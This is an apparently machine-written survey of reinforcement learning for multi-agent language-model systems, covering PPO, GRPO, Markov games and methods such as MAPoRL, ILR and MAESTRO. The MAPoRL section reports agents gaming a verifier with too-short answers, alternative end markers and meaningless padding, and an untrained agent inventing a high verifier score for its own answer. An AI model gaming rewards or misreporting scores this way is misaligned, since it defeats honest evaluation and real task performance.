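# Reinforcement learning for multi-agent language-model systems: existing methods and their single-interaction limits

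## What it means to train several language-model agents together

Multi-agent reinforcement learning for language models trains several language models, or several copies of one model, that exchange messages while working on a task. The training algorithm scores the result and adjusts the models' weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The agents may discuss a mathematics problem, play a game against each other, or divide a programming task so that one writes a program and another writes tests for it. Nearly all of this work dates from late 2024 or after, but it mostly builds on older methods. The update rules come from training a single model, and the mathematical framework for several learners in one environment comes from game theory.

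In this setting, an agent is a language model acting in one role with its own context, meaning the text it has received and written so far. Two agents can share the same weights and differ only in their prompts.

### A language model as a policy

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model already has this form. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word), and multiplying those probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The usual training objective, as *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) sets it out, is the average reward over prompts and sampled responses:

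$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, R(x, y)$$

The reward $R$ is a single number, here between 0 and 1, given once the response is complete. For a mathematics problem, it often comes from a verifier, which is a program or trained model that scores whether an answer is correct. A reward given for the final result is called an outcome reward.

A program that checks whether the answer is 42 has no slope for an optimiser to follow. The policy gradient gets round this by using the slope of the model's own probabilities, which is available. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the slope of the average reward is itself an average over samples, and anyone who can sample responses and score them can estimate it. The oldest version, REINFORCE, dates from 1992. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for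 LLMs*, give it in this form, for $N$ sampled responses to one prompt:

$$\nabla_\theta J \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(R(x, y_i) - b(x)\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Each response moves the weights in the direction that would make it more likely, scaled by its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline $b(x)$ and measures how much better it scored than expected. Without the baseline, responses scoring 0.8 and 0.9 would both become much more likely, and the small but useful difference between them would be hard to detect amid the sampling noise. Subtracting the expected score fixes this without changing the average gradient. Because probabilities always sum to one, $\nabla \log \pi$ averages to zero under the policy, and multiplying it by $b(x)$, which is constant for a given $x$, still gives an average of zero.

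### PPO and GRPO

Sampling text from a large model is slow, so it is tempting to take several update steps on each batch. With the plain policy gradient this often produces "destructively large policy updates", as Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, put it. Their remedy, PPO, compares the current policy with the old one that generated the batch. For action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$ (for a language model, the next token given the text so far) the ratio is $r_t = \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) / \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)$, and PPO maximises the average of

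$$\min\big(r_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. Take a token with advantage +1. Making it more likely raises the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2, after which the objective is flat and there is nothing more to gain from this batch. For a token with advantage −1 the flat region begins below 0.8. The minimum matters when an update has gone the wrong way. If a bad token's ratio has drifted up to 1.5, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term −1.2; the minimum picks −1.5, so the gradient still pulls the token back down.

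Schulman and colleagues tested the idea on seven simulated robot-control tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version that instead penalised distance from the old policy averaged 0.74, and using neither safeguard averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the results are limited evidence about language models, but PPO later became the standard method for language models too.

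PPO usually takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the eventual reward from the situation so far. Shao, Wang and colleagues saw two problems with this when they introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which is expensive. And since the reward usually arrives only at the last token, a value model that is accurate at every token is hard to train. GRPO drops it. For each prompt the trainer samples a group of $G$ responses, scores them all, and computes

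$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ now stands for the reward of response $i$. Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The rest is PPO's clipped term, averaged over the tokens of each response and then over the group, with a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A_i\big)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

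Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new-to-old probability ratio for token $t$ of response $i$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much two probability distributions differ. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64 responses and $\beta = 0.04$. Later work often omits the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does.

Suppose a verifier gives a group of four responses to one problem the rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and each reward lies 0.5 from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then makes every token in the two correct responses more likely, including any mistake the model made and then corrected, and every token in the two incorrect responses less likely, including any sound reasoning before the mistake. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each, so a correct response is reinforced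 more strongly when it is rare in its group. If all four were correct or all four incorrect, every deviation from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. For this reason, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant that keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response.

### Several learners in one environment

The methods described so far train one learner in a fixed environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that the standard theory cannot represent a second learner, because it treats other agents as part of the environment and so requires their behaviour to stay fixed. Littman proposed using Markov games, also called stochastic games, instead. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines a Markov game by a set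 of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. In a more general version, each agent also has its own observations, which may reveal only part of the state. This version fits language models best. The state is the whole transcript plus any files or tools the agents are working with, an agent's observation is the part of the state that appears in its context, and its action is its next message.

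The reward functions determine what sort of game it is:

- In a cooperative game every agent receives the same reward. This is the shared reward of most team training.
- In a zero-sum game the rewards always add up to zero, so one player's gain is another's loss.
- A mixed game, or general-sum game, allows any combination of rewards.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a familiar mixed game. In Albrecht and colleagues' version, both players get −1 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and leaves the other with −5. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Small changes to a reward can move a system from one class to another. For example, a writer might draft answers to mathematics problems while a reviewer comments on them. If both receive 1 when the final answer is correct, the game is cooperative.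 Rewarding the reviewer for each error it finds makes the game mixed, because the reviewer can then get more reward from a worse draft.

Learning by one agent changes the problem that the other faces. Write $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ for the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the writer takes action $a$ and the reviewer takes action $b$. From the writer's side the reviewer is part of the world, and the world's behaviour is

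$$P_{\text{writer}}(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{reviewer}}(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

The rules $P$ never change, but each update to the reviewer changes $\pi_{\text{reviewer}}$ and therefore $P_{\text{writer}}$. Researchers call this non-stationarity. For example, early in training the reviewer may object more or less at random, and the writer does best to ignore it. If the reviewer later learns to find real errors, ignoring it would lower the writer's reward. But the reviewer might never learn, because it gets no reward for good comments if the writer ignores them all. Littman calls this kind of outcome "locking up", where both agents stop learning too early at a point that neither can improve on alone.

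Littman's experiment with a simplified game of soccer on a four-by-five grid shows how much a policy can depend on its training partner. One policy was trained with Q-learning, a single-agent method that learns a value for each action, against an opponent that chose moves at random. It won 99.4 percent of its games against that opponent but only 26.1 percent against a simple hand-written one. Another Q-learning policy, trained against a second Q-learner, won 76.3 percent against the hand-written opponent. Littman then froze this policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and the frozen policy won no games against the challenger. This is partly because Q-learning looks for deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence. A language model samples its output, so it is less vulnerable to this problem. Still, a policy trained by a method that plans for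 the worst-case opponent won only 37.5 percent of its games against its own challenger, which suggests that a good record against familiar opponents is weak evidence of how a policy will do against unfamiliar ones.

PPO has two standard extensions to several agents, which Yu, Velu and colleagues compared in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021). In independent PPO, each agent has its own policy and value model, both of which receive only what that agent can observe, and the other agents are part of its environment. Multi-agent PPO, or MAPPO, gives the value model extra information about the whole state. This is possible because the value model is needed only in training; afterwards, each agent acts on its own observations. A value model that receives the reviewer's context as well as the writer's can predict a low reward when the reviewer has already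 made a mistake, so the writer is not penalized for a failure it could not have prevented. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) reports very good results for both versions on the field's standard benchmarks, so the extra information is not always decisive.

For language models, a value model that reads every agent's transcript adds a lot of computation. GRPO needs no value model and is the default in most of the multi-agent papers collected in Chenchen Zhang's *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). However, its group normalisation can become unstable when applied to teams without modification.

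Designers must also decide how many sets of weights to train. With weight sharing, one model plays every role, and the prompt specifies which. Only one model has to be stored, and the tokens of every role contribute to its updates. But an update meant for the reviewer also changes the writer. In a system where one model both plans and carries out the work, Zhang notes, trainers must take care to keep one role from dominating. Separate weights let the roles diverge but require more hardware. *FlexMARL* (Jiang, Sang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training cycle: the agents generate a batch of conversations, a rule or reward model scores them, the system divides the credit and sends each agent's share of the data to that agent's model, and each model runs its own update, for example with GRPO. In the real workload of merchant-assistant agents that the paper profiles, a few core agents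 handled over 76 percent of the requests. Giving each agent a fixed allotment of hardware left average utilisation in the training phase at 18.8 percent.

### Tokens, turns, interactions and series

Suppose the writer and the reviewer each send three 200-token messages about one problem, and a verifier then scores the final answer. The exchange contains 1,200 tokens and six turns, and it counts as one interaction. In most current methods, one interaction is also one training episode. The exchange would become part of a series of interactions only if the same two agents went on to another problem and carried something over from the first.

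| Time scale | In the example | What the next one inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or fragment of a comment | All the text so far |
| Turn | One complete message | The conversation so far, as far as the agent receives it |
| Interaction | Six messages on one problem, then the reward | In most training, no memory of what happened |
| Series of interactions | Twenty problems in a row with the same partner | Memory, reputation or other consequences |

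If the two agents exchanged sixty messages about the problem instead of six, they would still have only one interaction, though a longer one with harder credit assignment (deciding which messages earned the reward). In Zhang, Geng and colleagues' formulation, multi-turn training maximises the sum of rewards over the steps of an episode, up to the last step. If a careless comment would lead the writer to discount the reviewer's advice on the next problem, the sum would not include that loss.

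Training repeats the interaction many thousands of times and changes the weights between episodes, but the agents start each episode with a fresh context, and no reward from a later episode counts towards what they did in an earlier one. In a repeated game, by contrast, Albrecht and colleagues' definition allows each policy to depend on the whole history of past joint actions. Tit-for-Tat, a well-known policy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates if the other player cooperated in the previous round and defects if it defected. Such a policy is impossible when agents have no previous round to respond to.

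The programmer chooses where an episode ends. A repeated game is formally a special case of a Markov game, so the programmer could treat the twenty problems as one long episode, carry the agents' contexts from each problem to the next and add up all twenty rewards. This choice determines which kinds of behaviour training can reinforce.

### From prompting to joint training

The first multi-agent language systems did not train the agents as a group. Developers gave fixed models roles in their prompts and had them discuss or divide up a task, so any collaboration was a by-product of prompting. The next step was to train the models on good transcripts. In Zhang's collection, Multiagent Finetuning trains a group of models on varied chains of reasoning from their own interactions, and SiriuS builds a library of successful reasoning transcripts and trains on it. This is close to supervised learning,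 because the models imitate what worked. Unsuccessful transcripts get no direct equivalent of the negative advantage in GRPO.

Joint reinforcement learning methods appeared in 2025. Zhang credits MAPoRL, from a group at MIT, as the first method to train collaboration explicitly after a model's initial training. Zhang also credits MAGRPO, from August of that year, as the first work in Zhang's collection to treat language-model collaboration systematically as a cooperative game, with an algorithm to match. The stages overlap, since SiriuS appeared in the same year as both. By early 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had reported training an orchestrator, a model that assigns work to others, to direct up to 100 sub-agents in its Kimi K2.5 system. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell products in which many agents work in parallel, but their public documents do not disclose whether they use reinforcement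 learning to train the coordination itself, so it is hard to judge from outside how much joint training large companies do.

The open literature is easier to measure, at least roughly. Zhang considered 116 records up to May 4, 2026 and kept 84: 51 on multi-agent language systems and 33 supporting references, such as benchmarks and older foundations. Zhang classes 42 of the entries as reinforcement-learning methods and counts ten classical works on multi-agent learning separately. Nearly all the language-model entries fall within an 18-month window. Zhang chose and tagged the papers by hand and presents the result as a curated pool, so the counts show where researchers have concentrated but are not proportions of the whole field.

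With that caution, the pool leans toward entries that assign reward or credit to individual agents. Zhang tagged each entry that has a reward or credit signal with the smallest unit the signal reaches. That unit is the individual agent for 23 entries, the role for ten, the orchestrator for eight, the turn for five, and the single message for two. Ten entries rely on one reward shared by all agents, and half of those are classical methods. All eight units on Zhang's scale, from the token to the team, fall within a single run of the system on a single task.

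## Training agents to discuss a question: MAPoRL

A simple way to use several language models on one question is to have each answer it, show them all the answers, and ask them to revise their own. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, although no agent has to defend a side and no judge picks a winner. It often fails to help models that haven't been trained for it, and extra rounds can even lower accuracy. *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to make better use of the discussion.

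### From first answers to a reward

In MAPoRL, one interaction runs as follows:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. In each later turn, every agent receives the question, all the answers so far and a verifier's score for each answer. It then writes a new answer.
3. After the last turn, a majority vote decides the group's answer. If the vote is tied, the evaluation gives the group the accuracy it would expect from picking one of the tied answers at random.

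The verifier is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a number between 0 and 1. To train it, Park and colleagues generated many solutions to each training question, labelled each by whether its final answer was right, and had the verifier predict the label from the text. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, they used 20 correct and 20 incorrect solutions to each of 7,463 questions. A perfectly trained verifier would output the probability that the final answer is correct. Theirs classified 91 percent of solutions correctly on GSM8K and 92 percent on ANLI, a set of deliberately tricky questions about whether a statement follows from a passage.

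A wrong answer can still help the group, for example if it contains a useful step. A reward based only on an answer's own score would miss this, so the influence-aware reward also counts the answers that come later. Write $s_{t,a}$ for agent $a$'s answer at turn $t$ and $V$ for the verifier's score. With $A$ agents and $T$ turns, the reward is the average, over the ways the discussion might continue, of

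$$R(s_{t,a}) = \frac{V(s_{t,a}) + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}\, \frac{1}{A}\sum_{j=1}^{A} V(s_{t',j})}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t}}$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later turns. For example, suppose two agents answer over two turns with a discount of 1. Their first answers score 0.2 and 0.6, and their second answers score 0.9 and 0.7, an average of 0.8. The reward for the 0.2 answer is (0.2 + 0.8)/2 = 0.5, much more than its own score, and the reward for the 0.6 answer is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. The rewards for the second answers are just their own scores, because no turns follow them.

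Both first answers receive the same 0.8 for what came later, even if only one of them contained the useful step. The part of the reward meant for influence is therefore shared, though each answer's own score also counts, so Zhang's survey is not quite right to describe MAPoRL as broadcasting a team reward to every agent. An agent that added nothing to a good discussion still gains from it. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that many methods of this kind leave such free-riding largely unresolved.

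It is also unclear whether the influence-aware reward produced the reported results, because Park and colleagues list a simpler alternative, the cumulative reward, in their training settings, with a discount of 1. This reward averages an agent's current score with its own later scores and excludes other agents' scores. An agent whose answers scored 0.2 and then 0.9 would receive 0.55 for the first answer, regardless of what its partner wrote next.

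### The update

Each agent has a separate policy and value model for each turn, and PPO updates them all. Separate full-sized models would need too much memory, so each policy and value model is an adapter, a set of extra weights attached to a frozen base model. An adapter has less than 0.2 percent as many parameters as the base. An agent receives its reward at the last token of an answer and a small penalty at each token for drifting from the original model.

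To save computation, the value model receives only the question and the answer so far, not the other agents' earlier answers. Park and colleagues assume that the new answer already contains the relevant information from those earlier answers. This assumption is least plausible at the start of an answer, when the value model's input doesn't show whether the agent is building on three good solutions or none.

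The verifier's scores were easy to exploit. The agents began to write answers too short to contain any reasoning, so the researchers penalised answers under 50 tokens. Some agents then avoided the penalty by using other end markers, and on ANLI some padded their answers with meaningless text. Others repeated tokens or added stray punctuation after the final answer. The researchers made these problems much rarer by adding further penalties and, for ANLI, a prompt that checked whether an answer contained real reasoning.

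### Why train the agents together?

It would be cheaper to train one agent with a fixed partner. Park and colleagues use a small game to show why this might fail. Two agents work on a question for two turns, which they call a repeated game, although both turns belong to one interaction. In each turn an agent can collaborate, by offering a partial or exploratory idea, or act alone, by giving the conventional answer. Acting alone is more likely to be right immediately, so it pays more: say 0.6, against 0.3 for collaborating. But if both agents collaborate in the first turn, they achieve synergy and each receives 1 in the second. Without synergy, the best choice in the second turn is to act alone. An agent's total reward therefore depends on the first turn:

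| | Partner collaborates | Partner acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent collaborates | 0.3 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 |
| Agent acts alone | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

Suppose the partner is fixed and collaborates with probability $\pi$. Collaborating then gives an average reward of $1.3\pi + 0.9(1-\pi)$, which reaches 1.2 only if $\pi$ is at least 0.75. With a less cooperative partner, the agent will learn to act alone.

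If both agents learn, mutual collaboration is stable, since an agent that abandoned it would get 1.2 instead of 1.3. In general, it is stable when the synergy reward exceeds $2R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}$, where $R_{\text{ind}}$ is the reward for acting alone and $R_{\text{col}}$ the reward for collaborating. Here the synergy reward is 1 and the bound is 0.9. However, acting alone is also stable, because an agent that switched to collaborating by itself would drop from 1.2 to 0.9. We therefore cannot predict from stability alone which outcome joint training will reach.

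To choose between the two, Park and colleagues give each agent a small bonus for keeping its choices random and let the bonus shrink to zero. The result they rely on then selects the option that gives the higher reward against a partner who chooses by tossing a coin. For collaboration to be selected, the synergy reward must exceed $3R_{\text{ind}} - 2R_{\text{col}}$. (This condition comes from their proof; the statement of the result swaps $R_{\text{ind}}$ and $R_{\text{col}}$.) With $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.6$ and $R_{\text{col}} = 0.3$, the bound is 1.2, so the theory predicts that both agents will learn to act alone. If the reward for acting alone is 0.5 instead, the bound is 0.9 and the theory predicts collaboration. An agent with a fixed partner would then collaborate only if the partner did so at least 40 percent of the time.

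In this game, joint training therefore leads to collaboration where a rarely cooperative fixed partner would not, but only if collaborating would already be the better choice with a partner who does it half the time. In longer versions of the game, with 10 and 20 turns and 5,000 random draws of the rewards, agents optimised together also collaborated in the first turn much more often than an agent responding to a fixed partner, even when that partner collaborated 70 percent of the time. These results are calculations that involve no language models, so the practical case for joint training depends on the experiments.

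### What training changed

Most experiments used Phi-3-mini, a 3.4-billion-parameter model. Park and colleagues trained two agents over three turns, using 12,800 questions from a synthetic extension of GSM8K or from ANLI. They did not train the first turn, so that training would focus on discussion, and then tested groups of three agents. Trained agents became more accurate with each turn, while untrained agents did not, even with twice as many tokens per answer.

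The most informative test trained the agents on one dataset and evaluated them on the other. The figures are the accuracy of the majority vote after each turn:

| Turn | GSM8K, untrained agents | GSM8K, agents trained on ANLI | ANLI, untrained agents | ANLI, agents trained on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.482 | 0.482 |
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.712 | 0.486 | 0.499 |
| 3 | 0.640 | 0.720 | 0.468 | 0.507 |

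After discussion, the trained group scored 8 points higher than the untrained group on GSM8K. Almost half of this gap came from the untrained group's score falling during discussion. Compared with voting on the first answers, trained discussion added 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.5 on ANLI.

Training did not make the agents better at solving problems by themselves. Without discussion, Phi-3 scored 0.609 on GSM8K before training, while the policies trained for turns 2 and 3 scored 0.604 and 0.611. On ANLI, the three scores were 0.451, 0.458 and 0.453. Any improvement from training was therefore in how the agents responded to earlier answers.

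Park and colleagues call this a general ability to collaborate, but part of it may be a learned habit of copying the answer with the highest score. Every agent receives the verifier's score for every earlier answer, and the verifier is right about nine times in ten, so an agent could do well by copying. That habit would also transfer from one dataset to another. Comparing the trained group with a rule that picks the top-scoring first answer would be an obvious check, but the paper does not include that comparison.

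In one of the printed discussions, the agents do more than copy. The question asks how many new limbs a person will have after 15 days if a serum adds an arm every three days and a leg every five. The three first answers were 2, 12 and 4. All were wrong and scored below 0.17, although two of them had correctly worked out that there would be five arms and three legs. After training, all three agents answered 8. The untrained agents stayed wrong, and one of them made up a verifier score of 0.932 for its own answer, which the real verifier scored at 0.13. The researchers chose this single example, so it does not show how often discussion works this way.

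Training models to imitate good discussions lowered their accuracy. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 discussions with untrained models and kept the 1,280 that reached a correct vote and had the best verifier scores. Supervised fine-tuning on these reduced GSM8K accuracy by 11.1 points at turn 2, to 57.8%, and by 11.4 points at turn 3, to 52.5%. The researchers acknowledge that much more data might have changed the result, so the drop is weaker evidence against imitation than its size suggests.

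MAPoRL also paired Phi-3 with Qwen2.5-3B and with Llama-3-8B in two-turn discussions. The trained pairs did better than the untrained ones, so the method does not depend on identical partners. But all of these models are small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and most ran with their weights quantized, or stored at reduced precision, to save memory. The benchmarks are also easy by current standards. Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, answers about 92 percent of GSM8K questions correctly on its own. The results are therefore weak evidence on whether stronger models gain from discussing harder problems.

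### Incentives to correct and persuade

MAPoRL can also add four incentives to the basic reward. Two, $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$, reward an agent for changing a wrong answer to a right one and penalise the opposite change. $\alpha_1$ applies when the majority was right before the change, and $\alpha_0$ when it was wrong. The other two, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, concern influence, rewarding an agent when the majority moves from wrong to right after its answer and penalising it when the majority moves the other way. $\beta_1$ applies if the agent's own answer was right, and $\beta_0$ if it was wrong.

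Park and colleagues tested each incentive separately at strength 2 in two-turn discussions. Their summary columns have swapped headings, so the figures below come from the underlying transition counts. Each figure is the share of changes from wrong to right minus the share from right to wrong.

| Incentive | Intended to encourage | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | Accepting a correct majority | 0.1757 | 0.1924 |
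| $\alpha_0$ | Resisting a wrong majority | 0.0681 | 0.0678 |
| $\beta_1$ | Persuading others when right | 0.0151 | 0.0161 |
| $\beta_0$ | Being useful to others when wrong | −0.0227 | −0.0199 |

The $\alpha_1$ incentive helped, mostly because agents less often abandoned a correct answer that the majority shared (2.7 percent of cases with it, 5.3 percent without). The $\alpha_0$ incentive had no effect. The paper reports a small gain only because the figure it compares against does not match its own counts. The $\beta_1$ incentive had little effect, if the right-to-wrong share printed as 0.0686 is a misprint for 0.0069, as the paper's subtraction implies.

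The $\beta_0$ incentive was supposed to encourage wrong answers that contain something useful. Oddly, the majority moved from wrong to right after a wrong answer less often with the incentive (1.6 percent of cases) than without it (2.3 percent). The improvement came from the penalty, since the majority also moved from right to wrong after a wrong answer less often (3.6 percent of cases instead of 4.5). Turning on all four incentives in three-turn discussions raised accuracy modestly further. The paper gives no error bars for these comparisons, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

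### Why untrained discussion adds so little

Later work gives a clearer account of why models need training for discussion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, treat each agent as holding a belief $p_t$ at turn $t$, the probability it gives to the correct answer. Reading other agents' answers moves this belief, but if the others are on average no better informed, it is as likely to gain as to lose. What produces a trend is the agent's own criticism of what it reads. In their model the expected belief after a turn is

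$$\mathbb{E}[p_t] = p_{t-1} + \frac{\delta_{t-1}}{n_{t-1} + C}$$

Here $\delta$ measures how much more the agent's criticism favours the correct answer than its existing belief does, $n$ is the weight of the evidence the agent already holds, and $C$ is the weight added each turn. If $\delta$ is zero, discussion does not help on average, and any improvement in the group's answer comes from voting. If $\delta$ is positive, the belief improves, but by less each turn because $n$ grows.

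Discussion also weakens the vote, because it makes the agents' answers more alike. If the correlation between answers is $\rho$, then $N$ agents are equivalent to roughly $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$ independent ones. For example, five agents with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent agents. This would explain why accuracy often rises for a round or two and then falls, a pattern that Liu and colleagues found on three of their four benchmarks.

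The method trains a single model to criticise better. For each question, the model writes eight answers. The trainer takes one solution that reached the most common answer and one that reached the second most common, shuffles them so that their order doesn't reveal which was more common, and asks the model to consider both and answer again. A verifier scores the initial and revised answers, and a variant of GRPO trains the model on both. The tests used groups of five copies of the model. With Qwen3-8B-Base after ordinary training, a vote on the initial answers averaged 54.2 percent, and one round of discussion lowered this to 53.6 percent. After the new training, the vote averaged 56.7 percent, and discussion raised this to 61.6 percent.

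That is a bigger gain from discussion than MAPoRL's, and on harder problems, but the discussion took more computation than the vote, using ten answers per question instead of five. A vote over separate answers from the same trained model, with 32 answers per question on the competition problems and four on the easier set, averaged 65.0. So a simple vote over more samples can still do better than one round of discussion, though it takes more computation.

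Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the fairer comparison in *MARTI*, an open-source framework for training groups of agents. Using Llama-3.2-3B, they compared a vote over four answers with a discussion between two agents over two turns, which also produces four answers. Before training, the vote averaged 20.4 percent on three mathematics benchmarks and the discussion 19.5. After reinforcement learning, the vote reached 30.0 and the discussion 32.1. The discussion's lead is small, and one of the benchmarks has only 30 problems.

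MARTI borrows reward shaping from MAPoRL but bases it on an agent's earlier turns instead of later ones. One version adds a bonus proportional to $R - Q$, where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $Q$ is the agent's average over its earlier turns. This rewards an agent for correcting itself and penalizes it for abandoning a correct answer. Shaping had a much larger effect here than MAPoRL's incentives did. Without shaping, the discussion average for Qwen2.5-3B fell from 45.6 to 36.6, slightly below the 37.6 of a single trained agent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to instability and reward hacking when the reward depends only on whether each answer is correct.

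A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained for discussion with the framework scored 65.0 or 66.7 on the AIME competition (the paper gives both figures), compared with 53.5 for a single trained agent. The training used the AIME questions without their answers, so the score does not show how well the agents would do on new problems.

### Discussing in training, answering alone

Running a discussion for every question takes a lot of compute. *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ILR, a method in which models discuss questions during training but answer alone afterwards. ILR estimates how likely the models are to solve a question unaided. It prompts them to cooperate if the probability is below one half, and to compete otherwise. Either way, each model proposes a solution, analyses the other's and writes a revised one. The revised solution goes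 into the training data unless it is wrong and the first was right, in which case only the first goes in.

GRPO then updates each model, with a reward adjusted for how its partner did on the same question. With two models, an answer with reward $R$ receives

$$R + \text{clip}\left(\frac{R - R_{\text{avg}}}{R_{\text{max}} - R_{\text{min}}},\, -1,\, 1\right)$$

where the average, maximum and minimum are those of the partner's answers. This may do less than it appears to. The partner's figures are the same for every answer in a group, so without clipping the adjustment only rescales and shifts the rewards, and GRPO's normalisation removes both effects. The adjustment can change the relative advantages only when clipping applies.

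MAPoRL and ILR improve slightly on ordinary training. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 percent untrained, 52.3 after GRPO alone, 53.3 after MAPoRL and 54.1 after ILR with Llama-3.1-8B as its partner. Adding a third model to the group raised the results by up to another point.

Lin and colleagues also tested unequal models that do discuss at test time, using MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Before ILR training, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 49.8 to 66.2 percent by debating with the stronger Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 81.2 to 79.2. After ILR training, the stronger model still did better alone. It scored 81.8 percent alone and 79.4 after debating, or 80.4 when the prompts asked it to analyse its partner's solution first.

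### Training only part of the group

Perhaps not every agent needs training. *MAESTRO* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) trains only a central agent, which picks one of the answers the other agents propose. In the standard setup, three agents each write three candidate solutions. The central agent sends its choice to them with a short justification, and they use it in the next round. This works only if at least one candidate is correct and the central agent can identify it.

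An ordinary GRPO update would give one advantage to the central agent's whole output, so a correct choice would also reinforce whatever justification came with it. MAESTRO trains the choice and the justification separately. One part of its objective applies only to the tokens that state the choice. The other ranks the justifications for all the candidates, making those for better candidates more likely than those for worse ones.

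Most of MAESTRO's improvement on GSM8K came from generating many candidate answers and comparing them, rather than from training. Llama-8B answered 72.8 percent of the questions correctly by itself and 80.8 percent with a vote over several attempts. The MAESTRO arrangement raised this to 87.0 percent without training. Training the selector with GRPO gave 88.7 percent, and training it with the new objective gave 89.3 percent. On AMC, a harder competition set, the untrained arrangement scored 23.7 percent and the trained one 28.5 percent. Training had more room to improve results there because the untrained selector found a correct candidate only 46 percent of the time when there was one.

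*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains the critics instead of a selector. Three generators learn to answer questions separately. Three critics then receive the generators' answers and learn to produce better ones. A critic's advantage is twice the difference between its correctness and the generators' average accuracy, plus a small term that favours short answers. If one of the three generators was right, a correct critic gets about +1.33 and an incorrect one about −0.67, before the length term.

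The researchers say that this explicitly trains critics to improve on the generators. But the generators' accuracy is fixed before the critic answers, so subtracting it as a baseline does not change the average policy gradient. It can change how noisy the updates are and how much weight different questions receive, but the critic is still rewarded for a correct and short answer. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 39.9 to 41.9 percent on five mathematics benchmarks. The best single-agent training of the same base model, on a much larger dataset, reached 44.3 percent. Pulici and colleagues trained far fewer parameters, so their method takes little compute.

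All of these methods reward answers, and they treat a discussion as good if it leads to good answers. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) also rewards what agents tell and ask each other. One model plays every member of a team. At each turn it writes several possible messages from the same briefing and conversation, and the trainer scores them all and picks one at random to continue the discussion. The trainer scores statements and questions separately and applies each score only to the tokens of that statement or question, so rewarding a useful question does not also reinforce repetition next to it. Early in training the model rarely asks useful questions, so the trainer adds demonstrations for it to imitate, but never uses them to continue the conversation.

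## Training debaters and provers against a judge

Unlike MAPoRL, adversarial debate rewards an agent for exposing a wrong answer that a verifier would accept. Two agents argue over an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards each agent for winning. The judge may be a person or a model weaker than the debaters. The hope is that a judge that could not answer the question alone can still tell which side has the better case, and so can supply rewards for training a stronger model.

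### Why honest play should win

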